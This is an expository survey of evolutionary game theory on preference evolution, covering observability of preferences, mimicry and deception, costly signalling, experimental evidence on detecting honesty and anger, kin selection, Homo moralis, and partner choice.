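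Hidden preferences lead to selfish behaviour only if people also have correct beliefs about what others do. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, argues that this is too much to assume, because people who always stop a game early never find out what would have happened later. In the paper's example, Ann can stop at once, which gives her 1 and Bob nothing, or pass the move to him. Bob can stop, which gives him 2 and her nothing, or pass it back. Ann then chooses either 3 for herself and 1 for Bob, or 2 for herself and 4 for Bob.

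Altruists, who want the highest total, always pass and finally choose 2 and 4. Selfish people suspect that others won't pass, so they stop whenever they can. If a share q of the population is altruistic and people take each role half the time, the average payoffs are

$$\text{altruists: } 3q, \qquad \text{selfish: } \tfrac12 + q.$$

Altruists earn more than selfish people once they make up over a quarter of the population. When they make up half, they average 1.5 and selfish people average 1. By then a selfish person in Ann's place would do better to pass the move and take the 3, but those who always stop have never seen what happens when they pass. The altruists' advantage therefore depends on selfish people never passing out of curiosity or asking somebody who has.

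### A little visibility

Dekel and colleagues found that most of their conclusions about games in which everyone makes the same definite choice survive small changes in p. There is one notable exception. An inefficient strict equilibrium is stable if preferences are completely hidden, but the slightest chance of seeing them may unsettle it. Their example is a stag hunt with these payoffs for one player:

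| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Everyone defects and gets 2. Now some newcomers arrive who cooperate when they see that their partner is also a newcomer and defect otherwise. Against residents they get 2, like everybody else. When two newcomers meet, both see with probability p² and get 6 each. Sometimes only one of them sees, and the one who sees cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. If neither sees, both get 2. On average a newcomer gets

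$$6p^2 + 5p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + p + 3p^2$$

from another newcomer. This is above 2 for every p above 0. If people see each other's preferences only one time in ten, it comes to 2.13.

Newcomers must want to behave like this. At p = 0.1, a newcomer who has recognised another expects cooperation only one time in ten, so a fitness-maximiser in her place would defect. She cooperates only if she values mutual cooperation at more than 23, although it is worth 6 in fitness. Dekel and colleagues can assume such people exist because they allow every preference, but there is no other reason to expect anyone to value cooperation so highly.

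The payoff of 5 also matters. When only one newcomer sees the other, the pair gets 5 between them, more than the 4 they would get if both defected, so even a failed attempt to cooperate benefits newcomers as a group. If a lone defector gets 3 instead of 5, the average becomes 2 − p + 5p², and newcomers need to see each other more than one time in five:

| Chance of seeing (p) | Newcomer's average when a lone defector gets 5 | When a lone defector gets 3 |
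|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Mutual defection is as vulnerable to newcomers in Myerson's prisoner's dilemma as in the original stag hunt. Newcomers who cooperate only when they recognise each other average 20 + 10p when they meet, compared with 20 from mutual defection. Universal cooperation also fails whenever p is below 1, so neither outcome is stable when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

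These results assume that people sometimes fail to see each other's preferences but never misread them. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) shows that if signals about preferences are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable again, however often people receive them. A newcomer who trusts such signals will mostly cooperate with residents, who defect.

Even a small rate of mistakes can stop newcomers from spreading when they are rare. Suppose that newcomers in the stag hunt always recognise each other but mistake one resident in 100 for a newcomer. Each mistake loses them 2, so they lose an average of about 0.02 per meeting with a resident and gain 4 per meeting with another newcomer. They do better than the residents only if they already make up more than about one person in 200. Frank's honest people have the same difficulty spreading from small numbers.

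Visibility has a gentler effect on the lake if people can differ only in the weight α they put on a neighbour's fitness. Alger and Weibull mention a version by Heifetz and colleagues in which a fixed share p of pairs know each other's preferences and the other pairs know nothing. In hidden pairs a change in weight has only its direct effect on fitness, while in visible pairs the neighbour also responds, by b for each unit of effort. No small change in weight helps when

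$$(1-p)\,\alpha = \frac{p\,(b-\alpha)}{1-b^2}, \qquad b = -\frac{1+\alpha}{4}.$$

The solution is −0.03 when one pair in ten can see each other's preferences, −0.11 when half can, and −0.2 when all can, so spite increases gradually as more pairs can do so.

People in many games have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, Tu and Juang (2018) drew each player from a separate population. When players always see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. When they almost always do, an outcome can survive even though one side could gain without hurting the other. This is because newcomers on the side with nothing to gain would have nothing to offset their losses when they fail to recognise their partners.

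With two populations, an efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every p. With three or more, it may be unstable, because newcomers in several populations can change their behaviour together, and a newcomer's gains in some meetings may offset its losses in others.

### Treating outsiders differently

The handshake succeeds because residents don't respond to it. In Dekel and colleagues' model, people can see who the newcomers are, but their preferences concern only the outcome of the game, so a resident who defects because he likes the results defects against every partner. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, let preferences depend on the other person's type as well and kept almost everything else in the model the same.

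Residents can defend themselves if they can recognise outsiders. Suppose each resident of Myerson's game wants to cooperate with her own kind and wants anyone else to get as little as possible. She cooperates with other residents and defects against anyone she recognises as an outsider. Residents average close to 30 while outsiders are rare, and an outsider whom they always recognise gets at most 20 from them. Outsiders may also recognise and cooperate with each other, but they seldom meet, and they earn about 10 less than the residents' average each time they meet a resident.

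Visibility doesn't have to be perfect. Residents who see nothing assume that they are facing one of their own, so a defector gets 50 when they miss her and 20 when they don't. She does worse than they do if

$$20p + 50(1-p) < 30,$$

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Without discrimination, universal cooperation failed at p = 0.99.

Hostility to outsiders protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. Residents might cooperate with each other only one time in ten. This is an equilibrium if each prefers to defect when the other's chance of cooperating is above one in ten, and to cooperate when it is below. These residents have an average payoff of only 21, but newcomers with a better arrangement still die out because they get 20 from the residents.

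Herold and Kuzmics proved that almost any outcome in which everyone uses the same strategy is stable in this way, provided that p is high enough and people earn more than their *minmax payoff*, the most a player can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. Here it is 20, because she can always defect. Adding more types to the model can't overturn the result. No outcome in which people earn less than the minmax payoff is stable, because a fitness-maximiser could enter and do better.

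The residents lose little by being hostile to outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response anyway, and in games where harming an outsider lowers a resident's own payoff, residents rarely have to do it while outsiders are rare. A newcomer who behaves like the residents but would rather not punish outsiders gains nothing by leniency, because the residents treat her as an outsider too. This requires people to observe preferences very precisely, since they must recognise a neighbour who behaves just as they do and differs only in what she would do to a stranger.

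Preferences that don't discriminate between types are usually less secure. Suppose a population cooperates regardless of type. A second type might treat everyone present the same way but love a third type that doesn't exist yet. The second type earns as much as the residents, so it could replace them by chance. If a member of the third type then appears, everyone wants her to have as much as possible, so they let her defect and collect 50 each time.

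There is some evidence that people care who they are dealing with and what that person meant to do. Herold and Kuzmics cite a 2007 experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine, in which a worker's final wage depended partly on the firm's choice and partly on luck. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether a generous firm had been unlucky or a mean one had been lucky. Herold and Kuzmics acknowledge that such results could also arise if people punish uncooperative behaviour out of a habit that makes sense in repeated dealings.

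Herold and Kuzmics say that their result leaves the approach with "almost no predictive power" over outcomes. They also find it useful because it would explain how separate societies could play the same game very differently, each with its own stable culture. But a theory that fits almost every culture doesn't explain why a particular society has the one it has. Explaining the level of cooperation in a particular place also requires something more, such as its history or a reason why people there can't have certain preferences.

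The theory still makes a testable prediction about preferences, though not about outcomes. Where people can recognise one another's types, stable types should treat their own kind differently from outsiders, and treat outsiders badly enough to keep them from doing as well as the stable types do. This is bleaker than the efficiency that Dekel and colleagues derived, and the two models differ only in whether a person's preferences may depend on who the partner is.

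### Samuelson's challenge

These results depend heavily on p, a number that the modeller chooses. The economist Larry Samuelson made this objection in 2001, when he introduced a set of papers that included those by Ely and Yilankaya and by Ok and Vega-Redondo. He argued that if non-selfish preferences spread only when others can see them, the approach has to explain why others can see them. Gamba quotes his demand that observability be "endogenously determined within the model" rather than assumed. In 2011, Samuelson and Arthur Robson concluded that with hidden preferences the approach "leads to no new results", and suggested studying how signals of preferences evolve together with people's reactions to them.

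Herold and Kuzmics suggest that people might be able to see each other's preferences because those with different preferences look or smell different in a way they can't hide. Asking people wouldn't work, since they would have good reason to lie if their answers affected how others treated them. For Herold and Kuzmics's own result in the prisoner's dilemma, an observer only needs to know that someone is a stranger, not what he wants. This makes the assumption easier to believe, but it still requires that strangers can't pass as members of the group.

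In Güth and Kliemt's trust game, trustees with a conscience earn more if trustors can recognise them, while those without one earn more if trustors can't. Selection would therefore favour clearer signs of conscience in the first group and better disguises in the second, so there is no reason to expect p to stay at the value a modeller chose. Alger and Weibull similarly point out that if it is profitable to be taken for a certain type, it may be even more profitable to be taken for that type while maximising one's own material payoff.

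## Imitators, deception and whether people can read each other

In Güth and Kliemt's trust game, a trustee whom nobody trusts gets 0.4, and one whose conscience trustors can see gets 0.7. A trustee who looked just as honest but then kept everything would get 1. This trustee is a *mimic*, a type that shows the signs of a commitment without being bound by it. Whenever trustees benefit from having a visible conscience, they would benefit more from imitating one convincingly.

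Suppose every trustee is honest and trustors recognise honesty by an open manner. A few mimics with the same manner then appear. As trustees they earn 1 where honest people earn 0.7, so they spread. Trustors keep trusting open-mannered people until mimics make up 43% of them, because below that share a good chance of 0.7 is worth more than a certain 0.4. Above it, trustors stop trusting an open manner, and honest people lose the advantage their honesty gave them.

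The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* extend the point to all visible preferences. Natural selection favours such mimics, and "all bets are off" once the signs of preferences can evolve too.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, directed this argument at the usual defence of visible preferences, that tight lips or a flash of the eyes give people's feelings away. They replied that these signs, and their connection with the feelings, are products of evolution too. Many animals mimic others, and some people make a living by misleading others about what they want. Ao and Wu describe the likely result as a cycle in which a sign that works attracts mimics, who make it uninformative, and honest people then gain from a new sign, which also attracts mimics.

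Deliberate commitments are mostly hard to fake. Schelling's house buyer can't show the seller an enforceable bet without having made one, and a user of Ao and Wu's restricted AI can't display it without giving up the option to defect. Facial expressions don't guarantee feelings in this way. For tempers and consciences to work as commitments, observers must be able to catch mimics, or giving the signs must lower mimics' payoffs more than honest people's, or deceiving others must greatly lower the deceiver's payoff.

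### Paying to find out who is honest

Frank's honest types could protect themselves by inspecting their partners. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) adds inspection to the trust game and lets the habit of inspecting evolve alongside conscience. People in the model differ in whether they have a conscience as trustees and whether they know, as trustors, what kind of trustee they are facing. Being informed lowers a person's payoff by C in every encounter, but the information is useful only to trustors. Each person is a trustor half the time, so an informed person gives up 2C on average for each use of the information.

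If C is 0.05, the two habits balance when half the population is informed and 75% of it is honest. An exploiter then meets an informed trustor half the time and gets 0.4, and an uninformed one half the time and gets 1. The average is 0.7, which is what an honest trustee gets. Informed trustors avoid a loss of 0.4 in the quarter of cases where the trustee would exploit them, a saving of 0.1 that exactly covers the cost of the information. In general the balance lies at

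$$\text{informed} = \frac{1-r}{1-s}, \qquad \text{honest} = \frac{s-2C}{s}.$$

A population that starts anywhere else doesn't reach this point. Suppose 85% are honest. Information then saves a trustor only 0.06, less than it costs, so informed people become rarer. When they fall below half, exploiters do better than honest people, and honesty declines. Once fewer than 75% are honest, information is worth its cost again and informed people become more common, but honesty keeps falling until informed people are back above half. Güth and colleagues proved that in their model the shares of honest and informed people circle the balance point for ever. In their earlier work, where trustors decided for themselves whether to buy information, the population did settle.

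Honesty can also recover from a low level. If fewer than 57% of people are honest, uninformed trustors trust nobody and informed ones trust only the honest, so only honest people gain from meeting informed trustors. This recovery requires some informed people, but they earn less than the uninformed when fewer than a third of people are honest. Güth and colleagues assume that a few informed people always reappear. If C is above 0.086, information is never worth buying, and exploiters spread until nobody trusts anyone.

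All this assumes that informed trustors never make mistakes. Now let them trust an honest person with probability t_H and a dishonest one with probability t_D. Being trusted raises an honest trustee's payoff by r − s and a dishonest one's by 1 − s. Even if everyone is informed, honesty pays only if t_H(r − s) is greater than t_D(1 − s), which means

$$\frac{t_H}{t_D} > \frac{1-s}{r-s} = 1 + \frac{1-r}{r-s}.$$

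The last fraction is the temptation to cheat divided by the honest person's gain from being trusted. With r at 0.7 and s at 0.4, the temptation and the gain are both 0.3, so trustors have to trust honest people more than twice as often as dishonest ones. If they judge both types equally accurately, they have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

| Accuracy of judgement | Share of people who must be informed for honesty to pay | Highest cost C at which information can pay |
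|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.086 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.069 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.051 |
| 70% | 91% | 0.034 |
| 60% | Not possible | 0.017 |

Poor information also changes fewer decisions. A trustor who already thinks nearly everyone is honest, or nearly everyone cheats, has no reason to act on a weak hint to the contrary. If judgements are right 54% of the time, a trustor in this example should follow them only when between 53% and 61% of the population is honest. Outside that range he should treat everyone alike, including mimics.

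### Generosity as a costly sign

An honest person could instead do something that a mimic wouldn't find worth copying. Hopkins (2014), in *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, applies this idea to generosity. Altruists show their type by giving something away, and they get better partners in return. Hopkins finds that altruists who can mentalize, meaning work out what other people think and feel, have a larger advantage over non-altruists when they can signal their type, even though they give something up to do so. An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins (2010), *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling*, adds that newcomers who mentalize just as well but aren't altruistic can't displace the altruists.

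A sign that requires a sacrifice separates two types only if the sacrifice is worthwhile for one and not for the other. This could happen in the rowing boat. Suppose altruists put a weight of ⅓ on their partner's fitness, and partners learn each other's real preferences once they are in the boat. An altruist then gains 2.25 by rowing with another altruist instead of a fitness-maximiser, while a fitness-maximiser gains only 2.04 from the same change of partner. If people have to give away 2.1 before altruists will row with them, altruists make the sacrifice and fitness-maximisers don't. Altruists end up with 44.8 each and fitness-maximisers with 44.4.

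The margin is narrow and depends on the partners getting to know each other. If a mimic's partner keeps believing he is an altruist, she rows at 7.5 while he rows at about 6.9, and he gets 47.3. Getting into the boat under false pretences is then worth 2.8 to him, more than it is worth to an altruist, so no gift that altruists would make could keep him out. Mentalizing matters here because it lets a partner discover the deception after the gift has been made.

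Blumberg found the same obstacle in a University of Chicago dissertation, which models friends who do each other favours without charging for them. Altruists can't prove their altruism by refusing payment, because a selfish person gains more than an altruist from a reputation for altruism.

*Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms (2021)* also points out a drawback of costly signs. Once the better type uses a sign to find its own kind, its members keep using it even if the other type has almost disappeared, because anyone who stopped would be mistaken for the other type. In a population made up almost entirely of altruistic rowers, each would still give away 2.1 and end up with 44.8 instead of 46.9. Generosity is less wasteful than most signals because someone receives the gift, and if the gifts go to other rowers, the average rower loses nothing.

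People do seem to use generosity in this way. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay, 2007) reports a cooperation experiment in which people gave more when others could later choose whom to work with, and the most generous were chosen more often. This shows that public generosity benefits the giver, but not that generous people could be trusted in private, since a selfish person who wanted to be chosen had the same reason to give.

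### When skill at deceiving evolves too

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how preferences evolve together with the ability to hide them. Everyone inherits a level of cunning and some preferences, which can be of any kind. The lowest level of cunning doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more, because brain tissue uses energy or because time spent learning to deceive can't be spent learning other skills.

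When one person is more cunning than the other, she has some chance of deceiving him. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. He then does what he most prefers given that belief. She can't make him do something he wouldn't choose under any belief, but within that limit she gets the outcome she likes best. If she fails, or if the two are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

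Two numbers determine whether cooperation survives. The first is the *deviation gain* g, the most that one person could gain by doing something else while everyone cooperates. In Myerson's prisoner's dilemma it is 50 − 30 = 20. The second is the *effective cost of deception*. If level n costs k_n in fitness and deceives a person of the lowest level with probability d_n, it is

$$c = \min_{n \ge 2} \frac{k_n}{d_n},$$

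the price per successful deception at whichever level offers the best value. Heller and Mohlin proved that mutual cooperation is stable if g is no greater than c, and that if g is greater, the game has no stable outcome at all.

Suppose the second level of cunning lowers a player's payoff by 6 and works a quarter of the time, while the third lowers it by 9 and works half the time. Dividing each reduction by its success rate gives 24 and 18, so c is 18, less than the 20 to be gained. A third-level newcomer among cooperators gets 50 half the time and 30 the other half, which averages 31 after subtracting the 9. This is more than the cooperators' 30, so cooperation fails. If the third level lowered her payoff by 11, she would average 29 and die out.

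Where cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest level of cunning, since there is nobody to deceive and a higher level would only lower fitness. The cooperators also need the right preferences. Heller and Mohlin's proof uses coarse preferences like those that sustained cooperation in Dekel and colleagues' model.

Inefficient outcomes are unstable even when deception always works and barely lowers the deceiver's fitness. People at the top level of cunning can't deceive each other, so they see each other's preferences. If they got less than the best available outcome when they met, newcomers at the same level could displace them with Robson's secret handshake. Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt is stable regardless of how much deception lowers fitness, because nobody gains by cheating a cooperator there.

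The theorem holds for games in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, and in which a player can hold the other below the cooperative payoff. In games of pure conflict, cunning can spread without benefiting anyone. Heller and Mohlin's example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the second level of cunning reduces a player's fitness by 1 but lets them always deceive players at the first, there is a stable population in which almost everyone is at the second level. These players break even against each other, so their fitness is close to −1, although everyone would have 0 if all stayed at the first level.

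A more serious restriction is that people who aren't deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. When Heller and Mohlin let them see these preferences only with a probability p below 1, the prisoner's dilemma no longer has any stable outcome, however large the fitness penalty for deception. The penalty can protect cooperation from deceivers, but it doesn't help two honest people who fail to recognise each other.

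Heller and Mohlin didn't work out what happens when no outcome is stable, but they conjecture that the population would cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when several levels of cunning coexist and people do worse. This is much like the chase that Robson and Samuelson described, and in both, visible honesty can last for long periods but is never secure.

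### What strangers can tell about each other

Whether this could have happened among humans depends on how well people judge one another. The most direct test imitates the models. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. Of 198 predictions, 151 (76%) were right.

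The result looks stronger than it is because it was compared with a low benchmark. About 74% of the decisions were cooperative, and the participants predicted cooperation 81% of the time. Frank and his colleagues took chance accuracy to be 65%, the score expected from someone who predicted cooperation that often but at random. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object that anyone could have been right 74% of the time by always predicting cooperation. By that standard, the participants made five extra correct predictions out of 198 after half an hour of conversation. Belot and colleagues make the same objection to an experiment by Jeannette Brosig (2002), in which people did 8 percentage points better than random guessing. Robyn Dawes and colleagues had already found little ability to predict cooperation in 1977, when participants did 3 points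 better than chance in one experiment and worse than chance in another.

The evolution of honesty depends on how much more often people trust the honest than the dishonest, not on how often their predictions are right overall. Someone who predicts that everyone will cooperate is often right but gives honest people no advantage. In the 1993 experiment, participants expected cooperation from 130 of the 146 people who cooperated (89%) and from 31 of the 52 who didn't (60%), so their predictions contained some information about who would cooperate.

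Belot and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities. They used a Dutch television show in which the last two contestants each chose to share or grab a pot. The median pot was €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that contestant took it all, and if both grabbed, they got nothing. Before deciding, the contestants talked to each other and tried to seem sincere. The researchers showed 69 of these finals to 169 people, mostly students, who each watched four or six. Viewers estimated how likely each contestant was to share, both before and after the talk, and earned more for accurate estimates.

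Contestants shared 43% of the time. On average, viewers rated those who shared 7 percentage points more likely to share than those who grabbed. Viewers correctly judged that women shared more often than men and that age and looks made no difference. They were also right to give weight to unprompted promises to share, since contestants who made them did share more often. But viewers couldn't tell which of those promises were lies.

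Viewers did better when the host suddenly asked a contestant what he or she was going to do. Everyone who was asked promised to share, so the promise itself was uninformative, yet viewers became more confident in those who were telling the truth but not in those who were lying. Belot and colleagues call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who always has one last question. It suggests that mimics, who evidently had no trouble with prepared speeches, do worse when they have no time to prepare.

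The much larger body of research on lie detection gives similar figures. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 reports in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. In many of these experiments the researchers had told people to lie, so the liars had little reason to feel guilty, which may have made them harder to catch. Trained people, such as federal officers, do somewhat better.

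These results allow a rough comparison with the trust game, where honest people had to be trusted more than twice as often as dishonest ones:

| | Honest people believed or trusted | Dishonest people believed or trusted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan, after half an hour's talk | 89% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Bond and DePaulo, true and false statements | 61% | 53% | 1.15 |
| Belot and colleagues, television finalists | 47% | 40% | 1.2 |

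The third row is based on the assumption that viewers' estimates averaged the true 43%. None of the ratios comes near 2, but the required ratio falls towards 1 as the temptation shrinks. After a half-hour conversation, honesty could be an advantage if the extra gain from cheating were less than half the honest person's gain from being trusted. With the accuracy found in research on lies, the extra gain would have to be less than about 15% of the gain from being trusted. A visible conscience might therefore have been an advantage in the many small dealings where cheating gains little, but not in those where a person could get away with a fortune, which Frank's theory was also meant to cover.

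The experiments also involved strangers, who had only minutes to judge each other. People who have lived side by side for years may well judge each other correctly more than two times in three. Güth and colleagues list long acquaintance, along with detectives and people's looks, among the ways trustors become informed. However, people who have long known each other also know each other's past conduct and expect to deal with each other again, and either of these could keep a person honest without any conscience.

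A smaller body of work has tested whether people can judge trustworthiness from a photograph. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2013 that people did slightly better than chance when they saw only the face, but not when the picture also included hair and clothing. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* In one study, 131 students saw photographs of people and decided whether to trust them. In another, 266 students predicted how trustworthy people in photographs would be. Both groups earned money for good judgements. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved, whether or not the pictures were cropped.

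Where looks do go with honesty, the reason may be how others treat people rather than an involuntary sign of character. Slepian and Ames (2016) had judges rate people's photographs for trustworthiness. Two days later, those people played a game in which they could lie or tell the truth to ten different partners. People with trustworthy faces lied less, seemingly because they expected others to trust them. On this account, people with honest faces grow used to being trusted and live up to it. An observer could still use faces to help predict honesty.

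### Whether anger is easier to see

Frank's theory covers anger as well as honesty, and a person's readiness to punish could be easier to see than their honesty. Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Predictably Angry*, using the ultimatum game. They photographed responders before telling them what game they would play, and also filmed them. They then showed other people pairs of pictures, one of a responder who had rejected a low offer and one of a responder who had accepted one, and asked which was which. Observers were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Responders who became angry at a low offer were also more likely to reject it.

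In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, people could not judge trustworthiness from photographs, so these results are slight evidence that anger is easier to read than trustworthiness. The tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion. Picking the likelier rejecter out of two faces is easier than judging one face, because the observer knows that exactly one of the two is a rejecter. A fair comparison would use the same faces and the same kind of question for both traits.

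Proposers also have to recognise a responder's temper accurately enough for it to benefit her. In the example with 4 euros, suppose a proposer offers 2 to anyone he thinks will insist on 2, and 1 to everyone else. If he judges both types correctly with probability a, an insistent responder gets 2 when he recognises her and nothing when he doesn't, because she rejects the 1, so she averages 2a. An ordinary responder gets 1 when he judges her correctly and 2 when he misjudges her, an average of 2 − a. Insisting therefore earns more only if a is above two-thirds, the same threshold as for honesty in the trust game. At 55% accuracy, the insistent responder averages 1.10 and the ordinary one 1.45.

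A temper costs less money if it leads people to reject only very small offers. At an accuracy of 55%, rejecting low offers would pay if ordinary people were offered less than about 0.36 euros, or 9% of the money. So the faces in van Leeuwen and colleagues' photographs could be informative enough to make rejecting insultingly small offers profitable, but hardly enough for offers of 1 euro out of 4.

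Mimics are as much of a problem with anger as with honesty. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed and colleagues presented the experiment with the angry actress as a test of whether some expressions are honest signals of commitment. Reed thinks they are because faces are harder to control than words, according to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible*. That may be true of most people in most situations, but it wasn't true of the actress.

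Zhang (2018), in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, argues that an angry face probably conveys both physical strength and an intention to attack. Lowering the brow, raising the cheekbones and widening the nose could make a person look stronger as well as more hostile. Part of the expression may be harder to fake than the rest, because a weak man can frown but can't easily acquire a heavy jaw. But if observers are reading strength, they learn only what the man could do to them, and a strong man may still prefer to let the matter drop.

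False anger is also easier to expose than false honesty. A proposer who doubts a responder's temper can test it with a slightly low offer, risking only his share of that one division. A trustor can find out whether a trustee is honest only by handing over the money. This gives people with real tempers some protection against bluffers, but only when they deal with the same people again or when word gets around. In a single meeting, a bluffer who is found out takes the low offer and is no worse off than if she had never pretended.

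## Commitment compared with kinship, sorting and partner choice

A disposition that helps its owner because others can see it is vulnerable to mimics. But unselfish preferences can also spread when nobody can see anyone's character, if people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. In Myerson's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets people at random in a large population of defectors gets nothing. If three in four of her meetings are with other cooperators, perhaps because they grew up together, she gets 30 in those meetings and averages 22.5 overall. Defectors get only 20 from one another, so cooperation spreads. She doesn't have to recognise anyone, and nobody treats her differently for being a cooperator.

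Economists measure *assortative matching*, the tendency of like types to meet, with an index r, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own kind. The standard example is relatives. A child with a rare inherited disposition usually got it from only one parent, so a full sibling has an even chance of having it too, and r is ½. For half-siblings, r is ¼. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) adds non-genetic examples. If each school teaches its own business values, and 30% of graduates go into partnership with a former schoolmate while the rest pick a graduate at random, r is 0.3.

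### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that an act that lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises a relative's by b spreads if rb > c, where r is their relatedness. In Myerson's game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 20 and raises the partner's by 30, whatever the partner does, so r has to be above two-thirds. Full siblings, whose r is one-half, would cooperate only if the benefit were above 40.

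Relatedness is not enough for helping to evolve if relatives also compete with each other. If a woman helps a cousin next door to raise an extra child, and that child takes the place of another neighbouring cousin's child, the gene for helping gains little. Peter Taylor, and separately David Wilson and colleagues, showed in 1992 that the gain disappears completely when people compete with exactly the neighbours they can help. Siblings can still evolve to help each other because they compete mostly with people outside the family.

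### Homo moralis

Hamilton's rule concerns acts. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences survive when partners can't see each other's. They proved that the stable type chooses x to maximise

$$(1-r)\,w(x,y) + r\,w(x,x).$$

The first part is a person's own fitness given what her partner does. The second is the fitness she would have if her partner did the same as she does. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, and the second part applies that test to her own fitness. Alger and Weibull named the type *Homo moralis*. Its degree of morality is the weight on the second part, and the stable weight is r.

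In Myerson's game, a Homo moralis values her two options like this:

| | r = ¼, other cooperates | r = ¼, other defects | r = ¾, other cooperates | r = ¾, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Defect | 42.5 | 20 | 27.5 | 20 |

The 42.5, for example, is three-quarters of the 50 from cheating a cooperator plus a quarter of the 20 from mutual defection. At r = ¼ she defects whatever the other does, and at r = ¾ she always cooperates. She switches to cooperation at r = ⅔, the threshold given by Hamilton's rule.

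These preferences are stable because a rare newcomer meets residents with probability 1 − r and her own kind with probability r, so her average fitness from doing x is the same quantity that residents maximise when they choose x. A newcomer who behaves differently therefore does worse. The theorem allows newcomers any continuous preferences. When r is 0, Homo moralis maximises fitness, which agrees with the earlier results on hidden preferences and random matching.

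Homo moralis may also cooperate only some of the time. With payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers it by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. Hamilton's rule then favours cooperating with defectors if r is above ¼, but with cooperators only if r is above ⅔. Between these values, Homo moralis randomises. For example, at r = ½ she cooperates with probability ⅔, and two such players average about 4.6 each, compared with 3 if both always defected.

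An altruist who puts a weight of r on the partner's fitness often behaves the same way as Homo moralis. On the lake, with r at ½, both types fish at 3.64 and earn 16.5, compared with 16 for fitness-maximisers. Alger uses a stag hunt to show how the two types can differ. Suppose a hare is worth 1 to the person who catches it, and a stag takes two hunters to catch and is worth 3 to each. If everyone hunts hares, a Homo moralis with r at ½ values hunting the stag at 1.5, half of what she would get if her partner did the same, so she hunts it. An altruist sees that her partner will hunt hares anyway, so she would lose 1 by hunting the stag and help nobody. A population of altruists can therefore keep hunting hares, even though newcomers who always hunt the stag would do better.

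In *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) gave a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair it. They also found that the result fails if people can settle on equilibria in which partners play different roles. This is a serious restriction, because asking "what if we both did this?" is a poor guide when one person must steer and the other must row.

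### When relatives know each other's preferences

Relatives who have lived together for years probably know each other's preferences, in which case Schelling's effect operates alongside sorting. Alger reports that the stable weight on a relative's fitness is below r when efforts are strategic substitutes and above r when they are complements. It equals r only when neither person's effort changes the other's return.

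In the lake and the boat, the stable weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{r+b}{1+rb},$$

where b is the slope of the partner's best response. With r at 0, this gives the spite of −0.2 and the altruism of ⅓ found earlier. For full siblings it gives 0.23 on the lake and 0.77 in the boat. Kinship makes even the fishermen kind, but a brother who is known to be too kind still gets less of the fish.

Alger suggests that generosity within families may therefore vary between regions. Whale hunting in the Arctic needed teamwork, while on a farm one relative's work probably lowered the return to another's. Nobody seems to have measured whether Arctic families are more generous.

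### Choosing a partner

So far r has come from outside the model, but people also choose whom to deal with, and Wang and Wu (2026) model this choice in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Two partners can agree on any arrangement, including tossing a coin to decide who does what, as long as neither would want to depart from it afterwards. The population is in a stable state when no two people would both rather leave their current partners for each other. Fitness in these stable states determines which preferences spread.

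Suppose either partner in a game can make a sacrifice that leaves him with 2 and the other with 8, and each gets 3 if neither does. Whatever the other does, a person gets more by not making the sacrifice, so two selfish partners end up with 3 each, and finding another selfish partner doesn't help. If they could toss a coin to decide who makes the sacrifice and abide by the result, they would average 5. Selfish types lose out in every game where selfish partners wouldn't stick to any arrangement that produces the largest total.

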